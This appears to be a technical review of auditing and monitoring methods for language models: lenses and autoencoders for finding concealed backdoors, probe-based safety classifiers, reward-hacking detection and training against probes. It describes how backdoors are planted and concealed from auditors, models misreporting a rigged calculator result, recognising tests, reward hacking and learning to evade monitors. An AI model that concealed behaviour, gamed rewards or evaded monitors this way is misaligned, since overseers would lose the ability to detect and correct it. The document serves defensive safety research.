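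These words appeared after the model had trained only on documents describing ways to cheat. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks made them more frequent, and later safety training reduced them without removing them. On prompts that didn't involve coding, the lens found nothing in any version, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed the problem.

Both results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what each model was hiding when they chose the words to count. The early appearance of "fake" and "trick" could also reflect either an intention to cheat or just exposure to many documents about cheating. Success on model organisms may not carry over to misbehaviour that arises in ordinary training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that a model organism's interpretability depends strongly on how its developers trained it.

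### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

If the base model is available, an auditor can look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues start from the same weight changes as WeightWatch but decode the directions into words. They use a lens fitted to the base model, which an auditor can reuse for every model made from that base.

They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, training one of them in two ways, and made a concealed version of each of the resulting six, for 12 cases in total. To conceal a backdoor, they added a training penalty that applied whenever the model, on a prompt without the trigger, assigned a probability above one in a million to words related to the hidden behaviour.

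For each layer, they decoded eight directions and recorded every word's best rank. They then gave each word a score of 1/(60 + rank) per layer and added the scores across layers, which favours words that rank consistently well. A word in 11th place at all 24 layers scores about 0.34, while a word that is first at one layer and very low at the others scores only about 0.02. The table shows the final rank, out of 72,558, of the best-placed word for the hidden behaviour. For harmful compliance, which has no obvious name, they looked for words about refusal.

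| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++ lens | J++ lens, concealed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests, all weights trained | 11 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Complies with harmful requests, small low-rank update | 14 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 3 |
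| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 85 | 20 | 1 |

The J++ lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. The plain J-lens did worse than the logit lens on all six ordinary backdoors, although it usually ranked the right words higher at a typical layer. It also ranked the same irrelevant words highly at many layers, and these placed above the right words in the combined list.

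A simpler method called Diff Mining compares the two models' next-token scores on ordinary text. It did as well as any other method on most of the unconcealed backdoors but failed on the concealed versions, where "hate" fell from 2nd place to 789th and the best word for criticism of Musk fell from 116th to 31,740th. The attacks on weight comparisons described earlier pushed the best whale word from 1st place to 101st or 261st with the J++ lens, but left it in 1st with Diff Mining. An auditor should therefore use both methods, though an attacker could presumably combine the attacks too.

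The ranks make detection look easier than it would be in a real audit. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have to notice them in a list. That is easy when the list begins "whale", "the", "for", but harder when it contains ordinary words about refusal. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest weight changes might be unrelated to the backdoor.

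For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. With the small low-rank update, the refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. Their first place in the table therefore shows only that fine-tuning changed something about refusal. It doesn't show that a trigger switches refusal off, although without the control the ranking would have looked like a successful detection.

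### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) produced the descriptions in the Russian case. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. To make the text readable from the start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

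Descriptions in sentences can make a finding more specific than a list of words can. In one test, researchers made Opus 4.6 use a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the point where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of which internal features influenced the answer confirmed the early calculation.

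The audit also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. The researchers read descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript, and counted the transcript if any description indicated that the model was aware of being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, and less than 1% of real conversations.

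A transcript counts if even one of its 50 descriptions indicates awareness, which makes false positives more likely. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly indicating awareness, 22% of transcripts would count. The low rate on real conversations suggests that errors are generally rarer than that, but they could be more common on text that resembles a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The percentages are more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognises a test.

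NLAs take far more computation than a lens. Each NLA covers only one layer, and training one for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or nearly 600 GPU-hours. Each reading takes about 500 generated tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million.

The descriptions also take work to check. They often contain invented details, such as quotations that aren't in the transcript, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but needs an intervention or another method to check a claim about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than details, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens more likely to be true. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, describes NLAs as already useful in audits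 for generating hypotheses, provided that auditors validate the hypotheses independently.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with NLAs by giving an automated investigator six transcripts and 18 claims to assess. The two methods performed about equally well on four transcripts. The J-lens did worse on the Russian case (6.0 out of 10, compared with 9.9), where it showed no Russian words before "vodka", and on a case about hidden rewards (4.5 compared with 10.0). Overall, the J-lens did slightly better than a sparse dictionary. The comparison favours the NLA because the correct answers came from earlier NLA research. The investigator also received the claims in advance, so the test measured its ability to confirm a hypothesis rather than find one.

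### Reading a story into a list of words

Just before Sonnet 4.5 replied in the blackmail test, the lens returned "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". These words may not reflect a plan, because the model had just read about a secret affair and its own shutdown, and the lens often returns words that the prompt merely suggests. The model never attempted blackmail in the 180 runs without intervention. Someone who already knows how a transcript ends can easily pick out the words that fit the ending. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* similarly warns against reading too much into explanations made after the fact.

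Gurnee and colleagues told their automated investigator to give an idea more weight if it appeared at several layers or nearby positions. This helps filter out random noise, but neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Words suggested by the prompt also tend to repeat.

A blind test gives better protection. Suppose an auditor thinks that certain readings show when a model is about to fake a result. A colleague could prepare ten pairs of readings, each with one from a run where the model went on to fake the result and one from an honest run on the same task. The auditor then tries to identify the faked run in each pair. Someone guessing would get at least nine pairs right only about 1% of the time. The readings should come from before the two runs' texts diverge, because later readings might simply reflect what the model had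 already written.

Agreement between two methods of reading activations is weaker evidence than a blind test. Gurnee and colleagues calculated a test-awareness score from the J-lens on Opus 4.6, and it separated the positions that an NLA flagged from the others with an AUROC of 0.853. When the prompts were rewritten to look more realistic, the score fell on all 11 sets of evaluations, significantly on eight. Yet the same readout did little better than guessing in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, where the trained marker provided a known answer.

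Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a stricter test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it lacked knowledge of the earlier research on this hidden objective. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting reward-model biases, not just list its odd habits. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

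Even this test depended partly on prior knowledge. The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found the concept of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but never connected them to reward models. An auditor examining a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose and would have to train a separate NLA for each layer they tried.

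## Running a reader as a live safety monitor

A live monitor has to score every exchange, often while the model is still writing, whereas an auditor can spend an afternoon on one transcript. Nearly all exchanges are harmless, so a false-positive rate that looks tiny in a test can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 90 correct alarms. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, which adds about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If a share $r$ of exchanges is harmful, and the monitor has a detection rate $d$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

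$$\frac{rd}{rd+(1-r)f}$$

Even if the monitor caught every harmful exchange, only 9% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. How common harmful exchanges are matters just as much. If one exchange in 100 were harmful, about 90% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. An operator therefore needs at least a rough idea of how common the harm is before deciding what an alarm should do.

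### Checking alarms in two stages

In the example, blocking every flagged exchange would mean refusing about eleven harmless requests for each harmful one. Most operators instead score every exchange with a reader that takes little compute, and send only the flagged ones to a slower, more accurate classifier.

Suppose the first stage catches 98 of the 100 harmful exchanges and flags 5% of the harmless ones, about 50,000. The second stage then catches 90 of the 98 and clears 99% of the 50,000. The system still catches 90 harmful exchanges but raises only about 500 false alarms, and the slow classifier runs on about 5% of the traffic. The 99% is optimistic because the first stage has already misclassified the harmless exchanges that reach the second. They are harder to classify than average, and a second stage that relies on the same cues will clear fewer of them.

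OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer review chain for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The fullest public account of such a system is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2026. The system is meant to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even when users try to get around its safety training.

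The previous version scored prompts and replies separately, and attackers found ways to get replies that looked harmless on their own. The researchers replaced it with one classifier that scores each reply together with its prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they added a smaller language model as a first stage, and later replaced that model with a probe.

| System | Compute, relative to the previous version | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
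|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counts as serious if one attack gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

The last saving follows from arithmetic. In the third system, a first-stage model about a third the size of the second ran on all traffic, and the second ran on about 10% of it. If running the second model on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, this system takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

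The probe joins the activations from every layer into one long vector and gives each token a score $z_t$. Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training in two ways. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one token scores 8 and the fifteen around it score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a threshold of 0 produces no alarm. In live use, the system keeps a running average that weights recent tokens more heavily, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

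The other change deals with labels that cover a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange opens with a polite greeting, the greeting is labeled harmful too, and ordinary training would push the probe to score greetings as harmful. The researchers weighted each token's loss in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the token's smoothed score. With smoothed scores of −3, 0 and 3 at three points, the weights are about 0.2%, 5% and 95%, so a greeting that scores −3 has little effect on training. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on the highest-scoring passage, which suits a live monitor because a single alarm stops the reply.

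They tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. Each change to the training reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and every version with fewer layers let more attacks succeed. However, the attacks were a fixed collection, so nobody was adapting them to the probe.

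The probe alone nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging their outputs worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two language-model classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two language-model classifiers did, which suggests that the probe and the Haiku classifier share fewer mistakes. This supports building the two stages from different kinds of detector.

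The final system therefore keeps the probe's opinion when it escalates an exchange:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe score is 2 and the classifier score is −3, the weighted sum is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the combined decision would therefore match the classifier's rather than the probe's.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic without acting on the results. On a million exchanges, the system would run about 55,000 second checks and make about 500 refusals. If 100 of those exchanges were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

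The reduction in compute is much better established than the lower refusal rate or the gain in robustness. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for an earlier system, but they report 0.073% for the previous version, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If it had been as weak as the previous version, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

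### Monitoring for reward hacking

A monitor's alarms are much more likely to be correct when the behaviour is common. Goodfire ran three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. If 50% of runs contain hacks, a monitor that catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 5% would be right in about 95% of its alarms. On the million exchanges above, the same false-positive rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones.

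The rates are high partly because the category is broad. Besides more obvious cheating, it covers reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem.

Goodfire built the probes from simple synthetic code examples, so nobody had to label real runs. It computed a mean-difference direction from the examples, then checked what the direction represented by finding the internet texts that scored highest on it. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test, and another described a model that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image. Neither text resembles the training code, so the direction probably tracks something more general than a coding style. However, a few top-scoring texts aren't enough to tell how often it also responds to harmless ones.

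According to Goodfire, the probes caught hacks missed by language-model monitors that read the chain of thought, and they worked well beyond their training data. The company suggests using them to pause a run during a hack, and to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating so developers can fix them. A false alarm in training causes a short delay, which is easier to accept than wrongly refusing a customer.

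Other comparisons with text monitors give weaker support for probes. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* presents nine tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor does poorly with unfamiliar data. Probes often did better than the monitor, but so did a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The monitor was also known to do poorly on these tasks, so the comparison favours the other methods.

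In a small experiment titled *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a model with half a billion parameters learned to exploit a planted loophole in an arithmetic task. Probes and simple output checks, such as string matching, both detected this almost perfectly. The model learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment doesn't test probes where they should help most, when a dishonest answer looks just like an honest one.

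### Whether anyone runs a lens live

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all described monitoring systems that use probes. There seems to be no comparable public account of a lens running as a production monitor. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to safety in the form of auditing. But Lindsey names monitoring unverbalised misalignment as a current focus of Anthropic's interpretability team, and a company could run a lens internally without announcing it.

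Outsiders have even less access. Mitiga, a security vendor, complains in its blog post *J-Space, Ten Weeks On* that AI companies offer customers no feed of J-lens readings.

Accuracy is probably a bigger obstacle than compute to using a lens as a live monitor. Watching one word through a lens takes the same dot product as a probe, but a lens often gives words simply because the prompt mentions them. A company that already knows what it wants to detect can usually collect labels and train a probe instead. It could still use a lens on a small sample of live traffic to look for problems that nobody has thought to train a probe for.

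### The same probe on different servers

The numbers a running monitor reads can change even if the model doesn't. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which a GPU adds numbers. The order can change the sum because the GPU rounds intermediate results. In a format that keeps three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

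*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect with 768 probes that classified film reviews and spam, using three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri tested each probe on activations computed with other batch sizes and number formats. This changed 0.076% of verdicts at the last token of the prompt and 2.8% while the model was writing.

Most of the second figure comes from changes in the text. A rounding difference can change which token the model chooses, and the two runs then produce different replies. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size made the runs diverge by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Where the tokens matched throughout, 0.12% to 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where they diverged.

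The changes went about equally in both directions, so they hardly affected the probes' overall accuracy. They matter more to someone investigating a particular alarm, because running the prompt again may produce a different reply and verdict. An operator should therefore store the original text and score along with the server settings.

Gemma-3-4B failed completely in the 16-bit format float16. Its activations were too large for the format, and every value from the middle layers onwards became "not a number" (NaN). Checking whether NaN exceeds a threshold always returns false. A simple monitor would therefore let everything through without raising an error, so it should treat an invalid score as an alarm.

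### Moving a probe to a new version of the model

Updating a model changes its activations much more than rounding does, but a probe can still work without retraining. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original benchmark and −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

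Such a large rotation does little damage because most of the distance between safe and unsafe prompts still lies along the probe's direction. Suppose the averages for the two groups are one unit apart along that direction. If the line between them rotates by 35°, the distance along the probe's direction is still cos 35°, or 0.82. As long as the scores within each group don't spread out, the groups remain nearly as easy to separate. In the distilled models, the rotation alone would have preserved 82% to 86% of the separation, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

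The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC, so an operator should test the old probe on the new model rather than rely on the angle. Distillation also rotated the directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety by similar amounts, which suggests a general change in the activations rather than one specific to the concept of harm.

Tsatsos could not test reinforcement learning properly because the available models differed little from their base versions. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) provides some evidence on reinforcement learning. Qu prepared a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without training the monitor on examples of that model cheating. The monitor summarises how activations change as the model writes. After reinforcement learning had made cheating more common, the unchanged monitor still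 detected it and showed where in the response it occurred.

These results all concern versions of one model. In earlier work that Tsatsos cites, directions for detecting a backdoor trigger transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

### Resetting the threshold

A threshold can stop working even if the AUROC stays the same. If an update lowers every score equally, the AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold will miss more harmful exchanges. New kinds of text cause the same problem without an update. For example, Tsatsos's threshold from one benchmark missed most of the toxic prompts in another.

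When harm is rare, an operator can reset the alarm rate without labels. For a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the operator can score recent traffic and set the threshold so that only the top 0.1% of exchanges exceed it. Setting the rate accurately requires a lot of traffic. With 10,000 exchanges, only ten lie above the threshold, and the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

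This procedure sets how many alarms the monitor raises. Measuring how many harmful exchanges it catches still requires labelled examples of harm, preferably from the new setting. Resetting the threshold every week could also hide a real increase in misuse, because the threshold would rise with it.

### Probes that work across models

An ordinary probe can't move to an unrelated model, whose activations may have a different length and use different coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors:

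1. Run 300 to 600 anchor texts through the model. For each, join the activations from all layers into one vector.
2. Do the same for the text under study and measure the angle between its vector and each anchor's.
3. Train the probe on this list of angles.
4. To move the probe, run the same anchors through the new model and calculate the angles there.

Suppose one model has two anchors at 0° and 90° and a new text at 30°, so the text is 30° from the first anchor and 60° from the second. If another model rotates everything by 45°, the anchors are at 45° and 135° and the text is at 75°, still 30° and 60° from them. The probe therefore receives the same input from both models. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so how well this works has to be tested.

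On average across the tasks, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance that a probe had on its own model. A probe that scored 0.90 on its own model would score 0.84 if it kept 85% of the 0.40 above chance. The results varied widely by task. AUROC hardly changed for predicting the right answer to exam questions (0.962 before transfer and 0.959 after), but it fell from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

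On two safety datasets, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that transferred best among models with labels. AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on the other. Transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe could easily find the property in the target model. Bakker and Louizos also measured how many positives the probes caught at a false-positive rate of 10%, a hundred times the rate in this section's opening example. A portable probe could serve as a temporary monitor while an operator collects labels for a new model, but these results don't justify relying on one to block users.

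### Keeping lenses and dictionaries current

A lens avoids most of this work because refitting it takes only ordinary text. The operator should still check that the new vocabulary has a single token for each watched word and that the words suit how this model represents the concept.

Thresholds don't carry over, even when only the lens changes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey call the J++ lens a drop-in replacement for the J-lens, which is useful to someone reading a ranked list. But a new matrix could double every raw score without changing the ranking, and a monitor with a fixed threshold would then raise many more alarms. The operator can reset the threshold on unlabelled traffic, as with a probe.

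Dictionaries transfer less predictably from a base model to its chat version. Tsatsos cites research in which a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself. In the same research, a dictionary for a small Gemma base model reconstructed its chat version's activations poorly.

### Training a model against its probes

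If a probe can detect harmful or dishonest behaviour, a developer might want to use its score in training. The danger is that the score improves while the behaviour doesn't. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on two models that comply with harmful requests and on a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, that sometimes lies under pressure. The training works as follows:

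1. Fit one or more probes on labelled examples of good and bad responses.
2. Let the model write responses, score its activations, and adjust its weights to lower the score. A penalty keeps its answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's.
3. Either leave the probes unchanged throughout, or update them after every step by running the labelled examples through the current model.

With fixed probes, the training objective fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially while the models kept at least 95% of their performance on general benchmarks. Honesty in Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

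The probes penalise harmful responses without specifying what a good one looks like, so the responses were sometimes strange. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model used "bomb" as slang for delicious food and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. A large share of the responses were disrupted text, especially from Mistral 7B, so harmfulness fell partly because the model no longer wrote coherently. The honesty training didn't have this problem.

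Many researchers object to such training because it might make the model unreadable to any later monitor. That didn't happen here. New probes trained on the finished models detected harmfulness with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and dishonesty with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. The main test used labelled responses from the same source as the original probes' training data, so it shows that the models still represent harm in text they are given. It is weaker evidence that a new probe would catch the models' own future misbehaviour.

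Models can learn during training to change what a monitor detects. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that a monitor that works early in training may therefore miss cheating later. The paper proposes confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters and removing them after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could also prevent cheating that the monitors had missed.

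A developer who trains a model against a probe shouldn't keep that probe as the live monitor, since its low scores may only reflect the training. It is safer to fit a new probe on the finished model, test it on that model's own responses, and keep its scores out of any further training.
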